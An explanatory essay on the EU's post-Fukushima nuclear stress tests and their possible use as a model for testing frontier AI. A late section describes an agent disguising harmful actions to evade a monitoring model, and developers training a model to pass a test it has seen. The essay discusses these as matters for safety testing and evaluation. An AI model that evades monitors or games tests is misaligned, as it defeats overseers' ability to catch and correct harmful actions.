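# The EU's post-Fukushima nuclear stress tests as a model for stress testing AI

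## What were the EU nuclear stress tests, and how did they work?

The EU nuclear stress tests reassessed, in 2011 and 2012, how every nuclear power plant in the European Union would cope with events worse than it was designed for. The companies that run the plants did the analysis, the safety regulator in each country checked it, and experts from other countries reviewed the regulators' reports. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG), made up of the national regulators and the European Commission, coordinated the work. Some writers on AI policy now point to the exercise as a model for testing the most capable AI systems. Whether it is a good model depends heavily on the details of the procedure, which are less well known.

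### Fukushima and the trouble with a design basis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off the coast of Japan sent a tsunami into the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The plant's original design allowed for a tsunami of about 3 metres, and its operator had since raised that figure to about 6. The water reached about 14 to 15 metres above sea level.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat long after the chain reaction stops, so a plant still needs electricity for its cooling pumps and somewhere to send the heat. Olivier Gupta, later director general of the French nuclear regulator ASN, writes in ASN's *Nuclear accidents and developments in nuclear safety and radiation protection* that Fukushima lost its external cooling and every power supply inside and outside the site, and that cores melted.

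A nuclear plant's design basis is the set of events it must be able to withstand to get its licence, such as an earthquake of a certain strength or a flood of a certain height. More severe events are beyond design basis, and so are combinations of failures that the set leaves out. No plant can be built to withstand every conceivable event, so regulators have to set a limit, and they usually base it on probability. The Stress Test Peer Review Board's *Peer review report* (2012) treated it as good practice to design for the 10,000-year event, which has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any given year.

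People have to estimate the 10,000-year wave from a much shorter record, and they can get it wrong, as they did at Fukushima. The European Commission, in *Comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests") of nuclear power plants* (2012), attributed the underestimate mostly to "human, systemic and organisational factors". And even a perfect proof that a plant meets its design basis doesn't show what would happen if a wave exceeded it by one metre.

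A plant's safety margin is the distance between the severity its designers assumed, known as the design basis, and the severity at which the plant loses a safety function, such as the cooling of its fuel. A cliff-edge effect is a sharp worsening of the outcome from a small further increase in severity. Two plants with the same design basis can have very different safety margins and cliff-edge effects, but before 2011 European regulators did not generally require operators to work out either.

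The Commission concluded from the Fukushima accident that reactors need protection even against events that experts consider highly improbable. Greenpeace (2012), a critic of the nuclear industry, went further and argued that a scenario should be excluded from the analysis only if it is physically impossible.

### From a phrase to a specification

Günther Oettinger, the EU's energy commissioner, called for "stress tests" within days of the accident, before their content had been decided. He borrowed the term from the tests that banks had undergone after the 2008 financial crisis. André-Claude Lacoste, who chaired ASN at the time, recalled that Oettinger "undoubtedly had no idea what they were". Greenpeace credits the Austrian government with suggesting the tests.

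The Western European Nuclear Regulators Association (WENRA) was meeting in Helsinki on 22 and 23 March, and Lacoste proposed that the regulators define the stress tests themselves before politicians did. Gupta led the working group. By his account, he began with "a blank sheet of paper and two words" and finished in about three weeks.

Just after the Helsinki meeting, on 24 and 25 March, the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet, formally requested a review of all EU nuclear plants. It invited ENSREG and the Commission to work out the scope, drawing on WENRA's expertise. It also specified that independent national authorities should assess the plants, that peer review should follow, and that the results should be public.

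Gupta's group met on 5 and 6 April (ASN, *Preparation of specifications for the French audit and European stress tests*, 2011), and WENRA sent its draft to ENSREG on 21 April. According to ASN (2011), ENSREG mainly added a timetable and rules on peer review and transparency. The technical core remained WENRA's. ENSREG reached agreement at its meeting of 12 and 13 May, but the issue of terrorism delayed the Commission's agreement until 24 May.

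### Terrorism, aircraft and the separate security group

Oettinger wanted the tests to cover terrorist attacks. Austria and Germany backed him, while France and Britain replied that tests touching national security should stay in national hands, as AFP reported in *EU to test nuclear plants' safety after bargaining* (2011). The safety regulators objected that security was outside their mandate, and the European Commission's *Interim report on the comprehensive risk and safety assessments ("stress tests")* (2011) acknowledged that few of them had any responsibility for the security of nuclear plants. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament urged Oettinger, in *Nuclear stress tests* (2011), to reject the regulators' text, but he settled for a compromise.

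The regulators and Oettinger's staff then described the deal in nearly opposite terms. The World Nuclear News headline, *Terrorism thrown out of nuclear 'stress tests'* (2011), gave the regulators' version, while Oettinger's staff told the public that the tests covered the "effects of airplane crashes and terrorist attacks".

The tests start from the loss of power or cooling, whatever the cause, so an aircraft that wrecks a plant's power supplies poses much the same problem as a flood that does. WENRA had made this point in its April draft, with malevolent acts as one of its examples. But the common specification left out questions about the crash or attack itself, such as whether an airliner would break through a reactor building or whether a saboteur could get in. The European Commission's *Technical summary on the implementation of comprehensive risk and safety assessments* (2012) says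 that aircraft crashes were not an explicit starting event. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Slovenia chose to include them. The Belgian regulator, FANC, also included terrorist attacks as starting events in its *"Belgian Stress tests" specifications* (2011).

Everything else about security went to a new body, the Ad hoc Group on Nuclear Security, in which experts from the member states met between September 2011 and May 2012. The group sent governments a questionnaire and compared their practices on matters such as physical protection and cyber-attacks. Unlike the safety track, it did not analyse individual plants.

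### The three topics

The safety track followed the order in which things had gone wrong in Japan.

The stress tests first covered the natural hazards of earthquakes, flooding from any source, and extreme weather. Operators had to state the plant's design basis for each hazard, explain how they had arrived at it, and estimate how far the hazard could exceed it before fuel damage became unavoidable.

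The second topic was the loss of electrical power, the loss of the ultimate heat sink, and both together. The ultimate heat sink is where the reactor's heat finally goes, usually the sea, a river or the atmosphere. The third topic was severe accident management, which begins when prevention has failed. Operators described what their staff could do before the fuel was damaged, after it was damaged, and after the reactor vessel had failed. They also described the measures available for the spent fuel pools and for the containment, the sealed structure that is the last barrier between a melted core and the environment.

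Emergency measures outside the fence, such as evacuation, were out of scope.

### The method: assume that the defences fail

WENRA's *"Stress tests" specifications* (2011) required engineers to assume that a plant's lines of defence fail one after another, "irrespective of the probability of this loss", and to work out what happens at each step. Much other nuclear safety analysis weighs scenarios by their likelihood. In a probabilistic safety assessment, analysts estimate how often each chain of failures should occur, and they may give little further attention to a chain that is rare enough.

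Gupta's group assumed that a European plant had lost power and cooling and that its core was melting, then asked how much margin the plant would have and how much time its staff would have to act. These questions apply even to a plant on a river in central Europe, where an operator could object that a Fukushima-sized tsunami will never reach it. Gupta agreed that such a wave was highly improbable in Europe.

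Engineers had to start by assuming that the plant was in the least favourable state its operating rules permit. They also had to assume that the event hit every reactor and spent fuel store on the site at once, so they could not count on help from a neighbouring unit, and to allow for severe damage to the surrounding area. The Belgian version of the tests assumed that no heavy equipment could reach the site for 72 hours and that light portable equipment could arrive only after 24 hours.

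Loss of electrical power is one example. If the grid connection fails, the emergency diesel generators start. The Peer Review Board found that on-site stocks could typically keep them running for between 72 hours and eight days. If the diesels fail, and then any other backup, such as a gas turbine, the plant is in station blackout. It has only its batteries, which are typically designed to supply power for one to three hours.

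The analysis then compares how long the fuel takes to overheat with how long staff need to intervene. If nobody acts, the fuel overheats in roughly one to four hours in a large pressurised water reactor, about ten hours in a small one, and 30 to 40 minutes in some boiling water reactors. Even a few days after shutdown, a pressurised water reactor that is open for refuelling has only about one to three hours. Staff might intervene by connecting a mobile pump or drawing power from a nearby hydroelectric station over a dedicated line. Operators had to say how long each measure would take and whether qualified staff would be there to carry it out. If connecting a generator takes five hours and the fuel overheats in three, the plant needs a change, however unlikely the blackout.

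Operators mostly calculated these times using pessimistic assumptions, and some found in trials that their batteries would actually last six to nine hours. The Board therefore cautioned against comparing plants directly unless their calculations were equally pessimistic.

The stress tests assessed plants on paper rather than physically testing them. Because time was short, WENRA allowed operators to rely on existing studies and engineering judgement, but they had to mark whether each supporting document had been through the licensing process, their own quality checks, or neither. WENRA also assumed that the ordinary safety systems work within the design basis, since licensing had covered that, and operators only had to report the deviations they knew of.

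### A flood, worked through

Plants differed a lot in how severe a hazard they were built to withstand. According to the Commission's technical summary, the defences at Tihange, in Belgium, were built for a flood with a return period of up to 400 years, and Belgium planned to move to the 10,000-year flood. A 400-year flood has a 1-in-400 chance of occurring in any one year, or nearly 10% over forty years of operation. For a 10,000-year flood, the chance over forty years is about 0.4%. The change would make a flood that exceeds the defences much less likely, but the stress tests examined what would happen if one occurred.

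A hypothetical riverside plant is designed to withstand a flood 5 metres above the river's normal level. Measured from that same level, the top of the dyke around the site is at 6 metres and the ground behind it is at 4.5 metres. The grid transformers and emergency diesel generators both stand on that ground.

The engineers calculate what would happen to the plant as the river rises in steps. At 5 metres, the flood level the plant was designed to withstand (its design basis), the plant is dry. It is still dry at 5.5 metres. At 6 metres the water is level with the top of the dyke, and the plant still has all its power. The safety margin above the design basis is therefore 1 metre.

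When the river reaches 6.1 metres, it overflows and fills the site to a depth of about 1.6 metres, flooding the transformers and the diesel generators at the same time. Ten centimetres of extra water have taken the plant from full power to station blackout. This is the cliff edge, and the design-basis calculation would not have revealed it. If the batteries last two hours and the fuel overheats after three, the staff have three hours to restore cooling on a flooded site, with no heavy equipment arriving for three days.

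The operator can now compare three remedies, and might sensibly adopt all of them. Raising the dyke by half a metre increases the margin to 1.5 metres, but a flood that overtops it would still cause a blackout just as abruptly. Sealing the diesel building against water up to 7 metres does more, because a river at 6.1 metres would then cut off only the grid connection, and the blackout would not begin until the water reached 7 metres. A mobile pump, kept on high ground and ready within two hours, does not change the water level at which the blackout begins, but it may save the fuel afterwards.

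ENSREG asked for flood analysis of roughly this kind, with the water rising in increments, though only a small number of countries delivered it.

### The three stages

The assessments began on 1 June 2011. Operators carried out the first stage because licence holders have the prime responsibility for safety and also have the data. They had to send their regulators a progress report by 15 August and a final report by 31 October. Under WENRA's draft, they would have had only until mid-September.

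National regulators then checked the operators' work, imposed further requirements where they saw fit, and wrote one report per country by 31 December. The regulators kept the power to make binding decisions. Countries took part voluntarily, and Oettinger acknowledged that the Commission could not order any plant to close.

The peer review ran from January to April 2012, after a two-day trial in December on draft chapters that Britain, Finland and Germany had volunteered. A board of seven senior regulators and one Commission official ran it, with an Austrian member representing the EU countries without nuclear power. It had three parts:

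- **Desktop study, 1 to 20 January.** At least three experts read each national report. Together the reviewers sent in 2,014 written questions, nearly half of them about severe accident management.
- **Topical discussion, 5 to 17 February.** The reviewers met in Luxembourg in three teams, one per topic. Every country had to present its report to each team and answer questions, both those sent in advance and new ones.
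- **Country visits, March.** Six teams of eight shared out the countries, spent three or four days in each, and toured one plant there, which the team chose. The national regulator could comment on the draft findings, but the visiting team had the last word.

Reviewers could not sit on a team that was examining their own country. They were not completely separate from the countries they reviewed, since regulators nominated most of them and each country had a say in who visited it. But not all the reviewers were sympathetic to the industry. Austria, which has no operating nuclear power stations, asked the other countries 147 questions, while France asked 108 and Britain asked 45.

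ENSREG published the national reports and took questions from the public through a website and at a meeting in Brussels in January. It endorsed the final review on 26 April 2012. Reviewers visited eight more sites in September, partly to see reactor types they had missed and partly to calm worries about plants near borders.

### How big was it?

The published counts disagree, mostly because they count different things.

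| | Best figure | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 17 | 14 EU states with operating plants, plus Lithuania, Switzerland and Ukraine |
| Reactors | 165 | 132 operating in the EU in October 2012, 13 other EU reactors that had closed, 15 in Ukraine, 5 in Switzerland |
| Reviewers | 80 | Everyone on the Peer Review Board's list of reviewers, without observers |
| Sites visited | 25 | 17 in March 2012 and 8 in September |

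News reports from May 2011 put the number of reactors at 143, the EU total at the time. The Commission's later figures for the EU add up to 145. The Commission did not explain the difference, but Lithuania's two closed reactors at Ignalina would account for it.

The Luxembourg meetings involved over 70 expert reviewers according to the Board's summary, and around 90 according to the Commission's technical summary. The higher number probably includes some of the 18 observers, who came from countries such as Japan and the United States and from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Commission also reports that 23 sites were visited, which matches the total of 25 if it excluded Switzerland and Ukraine. The March visits alone covered sites with 43 reactors, about 30% of those in operation. For the plants they did not visit, the peer reviewers relied on documents and on what the national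 regulators told them.

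## What did the nuclear tests change, and what did they miss?

No regulator ordered a reactor to close because of the stress tests. National regulators concluded that there was no technical reason to shut any plant in Europe, and the European Commission relayed that conclusion in its October 2012 communication. The Commission also reported that the tests had identified hundreds of safety improvements and that practically every plant needed some.

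Both statements can be true because the stress tests had no pass mark. Operators had to find the point at which a plant loses a safety function, but nobody had set how far beyond the design basis that point should be. A plant with little margin therefore got a recommendation rather than a fail. For example, the Commission recommended that staff at every plant should have more than an hour to restore power or cooling. Olkiluoto 1 and 2 in Finland and Forsmark 1 and 2 in Sweden stayed open even though, according to the Commission's technical summary, their staff had only 30 to 40 minutes on pessimistic assumptions.

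The Stress Test Peer Review Board also found no sign that any plant was in breach of its licensing requirements, apart from minor deviations, yet nearly all the plants needed work. The social scientists Başak Saraç-Lesavre and Brice Laurent, in *Stress-Testing Europe* (2019), read the stress tests as a deliberation over what nuclear safety means, and the results fit that reading. The tests found almost nothing wrong if a safe plant only has to meet its design basis, but they found a lot wrong if it must also cope when its design basis turns out to be mistaken.

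### Recommendations, gaps and costs

The Board made four main recommendations for Europe as a whole:

- WENRA should write common guidance on natural hazards, safety margins and cliff-edge effects.
- Regulators should have the natural hazards at each plant re-evaluated at least every ten years, as part of the periodic safety review that European plants already went through about once a decade.
- Countries should urgently adopt the known measures for protecting the containment, which means lowering the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit, preventing hydrogen explosions and keeping the containment itself from bursting.
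- Plants should have equipment and help that would survive an extreme natural event, such as bunkered pumps, well-protected mobile generators, and rescue teams that can get there quickly.

The Board said only that national regulators "should consider" the last two points. ENSREG approved the report with Austria abstaining, according to World Nuclear News' *Stress tests on the home straight*.

The point about the containment was embarrassing because countries had agreed on measures to protect nuclear plants after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986, and the Commission found that in many cases they had still not carried them out.

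The Commission's press release gave figures for the commonest gaps among the 145 EU reactors in the exercise:

| Gap | Reactors | Share of 145 |
|---|---|---|
| On-site earthquake instruments missing or in need of improvement | 121 | 83% |
| Emergency equipment not stored where it would survive general devastation | 81 | 56% |
| Flood risk not calculated to current standards | 62 | 43% |
| Earthquake risk not calculated to current standards | 54 | 37% |
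| No filtered vent, which relieves pressure in the containment while trapping radioactive material | 32 | 22% |
| No backup control room for emergencies | 24 | 17% |

Some of these numbers look worse than they are. The 121 reactors in the top row include many that had instruments that could be improved, and the Commission's communication counted only ten reactors with none. The flood and earthquake cases are mostly in France, whose 58 reactors account for 58 of the 62 flood cases and 52 of the 54 earthquake cases in the Commission's plant-by-plant summary.

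French engineers extrapolated to roughly the 1,000-year flood and then added a margin, because they thought nobody could calculate a 10,000-year flood with enough confidence except on small rivers. The peer reviewers recommended that France compare its method with those of other countries. The figure of 62 therefore counts reactors whose owners had not used the standard method, rather than reactors that a flood would disable.

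The Commission estimated that the upgrades would cost €30 million to €200 million per reactor, and €10 billion to €25 billion for the 132 reactors then operating in the EU. It based these rough figures on estimates for France, and the low ends don't match, since 132 reactors at €30 million each would cost about €4 billion.

The day after the communication came out, the French regulator ASN (2012) complained that the Commission had not involved the regulators in writing it, and that the communication ignored important recommendations, such as planning for several accidents at one plant and for rapid help from outside. The communication mentions both, but its annex of main recommendations omits them.

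### Where the method broke down

The stress tests were supposed to assess each natural hazard at levels beyond the design basis and identify what would fail. The Board itself reported that most countries did not do this properly.

Engineers have established methods for estimating how much earthquake shaking a plant can take before essential equipment fails. Nearly half the countries used none of these methods and cited generic margins instead. According to the Commission's technical summary, most countries claimed only in general terms that their margins were sufficient, which left "no verifiable information" for working out improvements.

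Many countries skipped ENSREG's step-by-step flood analysis, arguing that a flood beyond the design basis was too rare to evaluate. The Board accepted this argument only where local geography made such a flood practically impossible. It was a poor argument in a review prompted by Fukushima, where the plant's owners had also thought the tsunami too unlikely to plan for. At the hypothetical riverside plant described earlier, skipping the analysis would have left the cliff edge undiscovered.

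Of the hazards the tests covered, extreme weather was handled worst. Some countries relied on recent historical data, and for some plants even the design basis was unclear. In Belgium, plants were designed for extreme weather expected about once every 100 years.

The analysis of lost power and cooling went much better, and every country completed it. Engineers could assume that the diesel generators had stopped and calculate how many hours the fuel would take to overheat. They needed more to find the cliff edge in a flood or an earthquake, because that depended on a model of how the water or shaking would affect a particular site, and most regulators had never required one. The Board blamed the short timetable and the lack of an agreed method. The lack of a method probably mattered more, because the results were poorest for extreme weather, where existing guidance was least developed.

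Countries that had skipped the flood analysis still identified improvements by judgement alone, such as raising the openings into protected rooms or adding temporary barriers. Much of the benefit therefore seems to have come simply from making people look at the problem. But the Board found the step-by-step analysis fruitful where countries had done it, and recommended that the others do it too.

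### The critics and the replies

Greenpeace called the tests far too lenient. "A more stringent review would have been devastating for most reactors," its expert Tobias Riedl said in Associated Press' *Report says EU nuclear plants need better safety* (2012). Greenpeace's experts and the Greens objected to how the tests worked and to what they left out.

Critics complained that operators had assessed their own plants. The regulators replied that the operators had the responsibility and the data, and that two rounds of checking followed. This is a fair answer to the worry that an operator might hide a known problem in its report. It is a weaker answer for problems the operator never looked for, because the later reviewers worked mainly from the documents. The Board wrote that the peer review could not verify everything and was no substitute for the detailed work of national regulators.

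The critics also said the tests were rushed. The Board agreed that the timescale was "deliberately compressed" but maintained that the resulting differences between countries had not affected the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with the Board's own suggestion that so few countries had assessed cliff edges because they lacked time. ASN pointed to the effort involved, which it estimated at 500 person-years. That is about three person-years per reactor, a serious amount of work, though much of it would have gone into writing and reviewing reports.

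The stress tests did not examine in any depth how decades of wear affect a plant's ability to survive an extreme event. Critics of this gap later got most of what they wanted. In October 2012 the Commission recommended that regulators cover ageing in future reviews, and ageing became the subject of the next Europe-wide peer review.

The regulators had handed most security questions to a separate group. The Commission admitted that even together, the safety and security reviews did not answer every relevant question about aircraft crashes. At a seminar it held in September 2012, experts reported that new plants must withstand the impact of a large aircraft without any radioactive release outside the containment, while countries used different methods for existing plants. Participants still wanted to keep safety and security separate, because different authorities handle them and far less of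 the security work can be made public.

The regulators said that evacuation and other emergency plans outside the plant fence were beyond their mandate. The Board acknowledged "a strong demand" from the public for European action on them. According to the Commission, 47 EU plants, with 111 reactors between them, each had more than 100,000 people living within 30 kilometres. The Commission started a study of the existing arrangements, but leaving these plans out of the tests was a large omission, given how many people had to leave their homes after the Fukushima accident.

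### France's hardened core and rapid response force

France, which had more reactors than any other country in the exercise, went further than the European specification required. Its nuclear regulator, ASN, extended the tests to all nuclear facilities and to human and organisational factors. In 2011 it examined 80 priority facilities, carried out special inspections at each, and then made the improvements binding.

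The main change was the hardened core, a limited set of equipment and organisational measures that must keep working in conditions much worse than the plant's design basis. It is meant to prevent a reactor core from melting or slow the accident, limit large radioactive releases, and let staff keep managing the emergency. At the hypothetical riverside plant, raising the dyke would keep more floods out. A hardened core would protect the few pumps, generators and instruments that matter most if water got in anyway.

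The hardened core was only partly new. Switzerland, Germany, Belgium and one Finnish plant already had similar bunkered systems, with their own diesel-driven pumps, water supplies and small generators that could run for at least 24 hours. The hardened core adds trained staff and procedures for a wide range of extreme events. Many of the peer reviewers thought the concept needed more study before it could become a European standard.

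Protected equipment on a site eventually runs short of fuel and of people to operate it, especially if several reactors have an emergency at once. France therefore also planned a rapid response force, with emergency equipment stored centrally for use at several sites. The Commission's technical summary calls it the Rapid Action Force. The hardened core would give the force time to arrive. France also planned fixed or mobile supplies so that staff could still lower the pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit.

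Other regulators reviewed the French plan in 2013 and called its content and deadlines ambitious, according to ASN. France filed its final report on the stress tests in December 2020, as ENSREG records.

### How much was finished, and when

ENSREG agreed an overall action plan in July 2012, and each country then wrote a national action plan listing its improvements and their deadlines. In April 2013, 64 experts spent five days in Brussels reviewing the national plans on ENSREG's behalf. The Commission wanted countries to complete the vast majority of the improvements by 2015.

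Many took much longer. Progress was slow even on filtered vents, although the Board had called for urgent work on the containment. NS Energy, a trade publication, reported in 2013 that many countries, including Britain and Spain, were still studying whether to install them. Finland filed its final report in March 2021, and Bulgaria and the Czech Republic filed theirs in October 2023, more than twelve years after Fukushima. These dates are only a rough guide to progress, since a country may finish most of its work years before it closes the last item.

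ENSI, the Swiss regulator, recalls in *Ten Years on from Fukushima (3/6)* that participants became less interested in monitoring the improvements after the second round of follow-up, although some countries had not finished. Greenpeace (2021) noticed the same decline from outside, reporting that after 2015 some countries published several updates to their plans and others published none. Greenpeace had followed the plans from the start and had commissioned a review of them, Becker and Lorenz's *Critical Review of the National Action Plans (NAcP)* (2013).

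ENSREG published progress summaries in 2019, 2021 and 2024. The European Commission says no more are planned, though ENSREG will keep monitoring the countries that still have open actions. Countries have always been responsible for carrying out the recommendations themselves, so the pressure on a slow country came mainly from publicity and its peers. That pressure is weakest late in the process, when the easy actions are done and few people are still following progress.

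### Would the upgrades have happened anyway?

Some of the upgrades clearly would have happened anyway. Several countries had installed equipment to protect the containment before Fukushima, and some plants already had mobile generators or were buying them. The Board reported that regulators had accelerated "a large number of previously scheduled activities", which means that the tests, or the accident itself, brought forward upgrades that were already planned.

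National reviews would have produced other changes anyway. Many regulators ordered checks before ENSREG had agreed its specification. Switzerland offers a fairly clean comparison because its regulator, ENSI, drew up its own action plans after Fukushima, independently of the EU exercise. ENSI credits the stress test with revealing eight open points, including whether the seals that isolate a containment would survive an earthquake and whether debris could block rivers at bridges and weirs. The Swiss operators supplied the missing evidence and made some modifications. The stress test was therefore a useful but modest addition for a country with an active regulator.

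The effect was probably larger in countries that delayed their final decisions until they could compare their plans with the peer review's results. Foreign reviewers could also question practices that a national regulator took for granted, as when they recommended that France use probabilistic analysis in setting its earthquake standards. No one can say how much of the €10 billion to €25 billion belongs in each category, because the accident, the national reviews and the European tests all added pressure for safety improvements within about a year of each other.

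### From a one-off exercise to a regular one

The Board regarded the peer review as an exceptional effort that countries could not repeat often. In response, the EU made later reviews narrower. Directive 2014/87/Euratom, which amended the EU's nuclear safety law, requires a topical peer review, covering a single safety topic, at least every six years. It also strengthens the independence of regulators and requires a periodic safety review of each installation at least every ten years, which turned part of the Board's advice into law.

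ENSREG's *Topical Peer Reviews* describes a process that draws on the stress tests, moving from national assessments to peer review and then follow-up. The first review, from 2016 to 2018, covered ageing. Nineteen countries took part, and experts and members of the public submitted over 2,300 questions, more than the reviewers had asked in 2012. The reviewers highlighted weaknesses in areas such as the monitoring of concealed pipework.

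The latest round ran from 2021 to 2025 and examined fire protection, which ENSREG chose partly because the post-Fukushima assessments had not covered it. Twenty-two countries took part, and the reviewers identified 54 areas for improvement at national level. ENSREG expected to publish the resulting action plans in 2025 and 2026. It is still discussing a topic for the third round, which will run from 2027 to 2031.

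The stress tests also spread beyond the original 17 countries. Armenia, Belarus and Türkiye later carried out tests on the same model, while Russia reassessed its plants by its own method. ENSREG can review a non-EU country's tests only if that country's regulator agrees. European Interest reported that a team of 17 experts judged the safety features of the plant in Belarus adequate but made recommendations that needed thorough follow-up. Armenia's follow-up has lasted longest. ENSREG sent a team to check on the country's action plan in November 2025 and discussed the findings the following March.

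## Who has proposed this for AI, and what would an AI version involve?

Nobody seems to have published a detailed plan for an AI version of the EU nuclear stress tests. The idea appears at most as a passing comparison, and the works that seem most likely to develop it draw on other sources. Anyone describing an AI version therefore has to infer it from the nuclear procedure and from the testing that AI companies and governments already do.

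### Where writers on AI look instead

Writers on AI policy often draw on nuclear history, but more on weapons and treaties than on power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI and sorts them into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. Reactor stress tests would belong in the last group. The best-known borrowings are of a different kind, such as proposals for an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Manhattan Project.

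In December 2024, Microsoft began gathering experts from eight fields, including nuclear energy, to draw lessons for AI testing. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups nuclear energy with aviation, medical devices and pharmaceuticals as fields with strict tests before anything goes into use. Reactors do go through such tests to get a licence, but the EU stress tests examined plants that already had one. The nuclear case study for Microsoft's series, by Cantero, Poletto Antonacci and colleagues in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, presents testing as an objective way to demonstrate that a facility meets specific requirements. The stress tests mostly assumed that plants met their requirements and examined what would happen if those requirements were too low.

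Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, worry about rare failures that spread between systems, much as nuclear regulators did after Fukushima. They want governments to act on early and incomplete evidence, such as interim results from red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. But they take their precedents from climate policy, finance and public health. Other work in this literature does refer to Fukushima. For example, *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites the official Japanese inquiry into the accident.

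The phrase "AI stress test" is also used for an unrelated kind of test, which checks whether banks could survive market shocks caused by AI. In January 2026, a committee of the British Parliament called on regulators to run such tests, according to Claims Journal's *UK Lawmakers Call for AI Stress Tests on Banks as Risks Mount* (2026).

### The rival model: bank stress tests

Bank stress tests, which gave the nuclear tests their name, are a better-developed model for AI. Judge explains how they work in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. The regulator writes a scenario, usually a deep recession with rising unemployment and falling asset values. Each bank supplies its data, and the regulator uses its own model to estimate how much capital the bank would have left. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its owners, and it absorbs losses. If too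 little would remain, the regulator usually makes the bank build up more by cutting dividends and share buybacks.

Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and the regulator wants it to have at least $5 billion left after a hypothetical recession. If the recession would cost the bank $8 billion, it would have $4 billion left, which is $1 billion too little. The nuclear test had no pass mark, so an operator could not fail in this way.

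Microsoft classifies bank stress tests as an adaptive approach, in which regulators may use testing more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. That description fits the EU nuclear tests better than it fits bank stress tests that can stop a bank from paying its shareholders.

The first American bank stress test, in 2009, had several parts that an AI regulator might want to copy. InsuranceNewsNet's *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (2025) lists a scenario with a further severe fall in house prices, models that estimated each bank's losses in that scenario, a capital figure for each bank, and published results. Judge adds that money was critical to the test's credibility. Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to rescue any bank that failed to raise capital privately. Regulators hesitate to run a public test that might expose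 a weak bank unless they can deal with the consequences. An AI regulator would probably hesitate too if it could do nothing about a dangerous model except warn the public.

Bank stress tests are limited by their scenarios. The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their regulator's stress tests before 2008 and then needed about $190 billion of public money. The regulator had used an outdated model and a worst-case scenario that was milder than what happened. Informa Connect makes a similar complaint about the 2026 American test, which assumes that interest rates fall in a recession, although Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 after rates had risen. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) recommends using several scenarios, with banks and supervisors each building their own models.

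The nuclear method is less exposed to this problem because engineers assumed a loss of power, whatever its cause. This is an advantage for AI, because there is no record of AI disasters comparable to the long history of recessions that bank regulators can draw on to write scenarios.

Regulators also have to decide whether to keep the test secret. A bank that knows the regulator's exact model can arrange its business to pass, and the US Federal Reserve long kept its models private for that reason. It has recently become more open, partly on the grounds that an exercise with binding consequences should be accountable to the public. AI developers could likewise train a model to do well on a test they had seen. But the nuclear regulators published their questions in advance, and this did little harm, because an operator can't do much to improve its answer to a question such as how many hours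 its fuel takes to overheat without improving the plant.

### What AI developers already call a stress test

AI developers also use the term in another sense. An alignment stress test examines a method for making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual steps. Testers identify a key property on which the safety argument for the method relies. A red team then searches for counterexamples, and is free to choose the worst situations it can think of. If the team finds a counterexample, the method has a vulnerability.

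For instance, a developer might argue that its AI agent is safe because a second model monitors everything the agent does. The argument depends on the monitor recognising a harmful action even when the agent disguises it. The red team tests this by disguising harmful actions in as many ways as it can. If the monitor misses one, the argument fails as it stands. Catching a thousand out of a thousand would support the argument, but only for the disguises that the team thought of.

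Google DeepMind acknowledges this limit. Its researchers try to use stronger attacks than they expect in the real world, but there may always be an attack that nobody tried. They conclude that stress tests are better at finding vulnerabilities than at providing guarantees.

An alignment stress test therefore checks whether a safeguard can fail, whereas the nuclear engineers assumed that safeguards had failed and worked out what would happen next. If a red team can't get past the monitor, the developer has some reason to trust it. In a nuclear-style test, testers would switch the monitor off anyway and examine what protection remained. This would avoid the weak point of the alignment test, whose result depends on how inventive the red team is. But it would not show how likely the monitor is to fail or how to fix it, so a developer would want both kinds of test.

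### The nuclear stages and AI oversight in late 2026

AI oversight has pieces of most stages of the nuclear exercise, from the common specification to the published follow-up, but nobody has combined them.

In 2011 every nuclear operator answered the same questions under a common specification, and AI developers have no equivalent. The nearest thing is the EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks. The Act defines these risks by their "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects", and Kolt and colleagues object that this largely ignores unpredictable chains of failure. Reasonably foreseeable effects are roughly equivalent to a nuclear plant's design basis, the set of events it is built to withstand, whereas the stress tests examined events beyond the design basis.

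The United States is still debating basic rules for AI. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes a few days in early June 2026 when the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI and OpenAI published a blueprint for federal rules, while a bipartisan draft bill was before Congress. Three states already have laws on developers' safety frameworks, the documents in which they explain how they will manage severe risks, according to *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

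A specification for AI stress tests could borrow from cybersecurity. CADE's *ENISA unveils cyber stress testing handbook to strengthen critical infrastructure resilience* reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency has written a guide to help national authorities test whether organisations can keep critical services going. The guide is closer to software than anything in the nuclear tests, though it concerns organisations that suffer an incident rather than AI systems that cause one.

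**Self-assessment.** Developers already assess their own models, but they choose many of the tests themselves and publish the results when they release a model, which makes it hard to compare companies. After reviewing other fields, Microsoft also identified standardisation as a quality that AI testing needs.

**Official review** is the most developed stage, at least in the EU. The European Commission has adopted a regulation on how it will evaluate, with help from independent experts, general-purpose models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the regulation took effect on 10 August 2026 and also covers the procedure for fines. PPC Land reports that these can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

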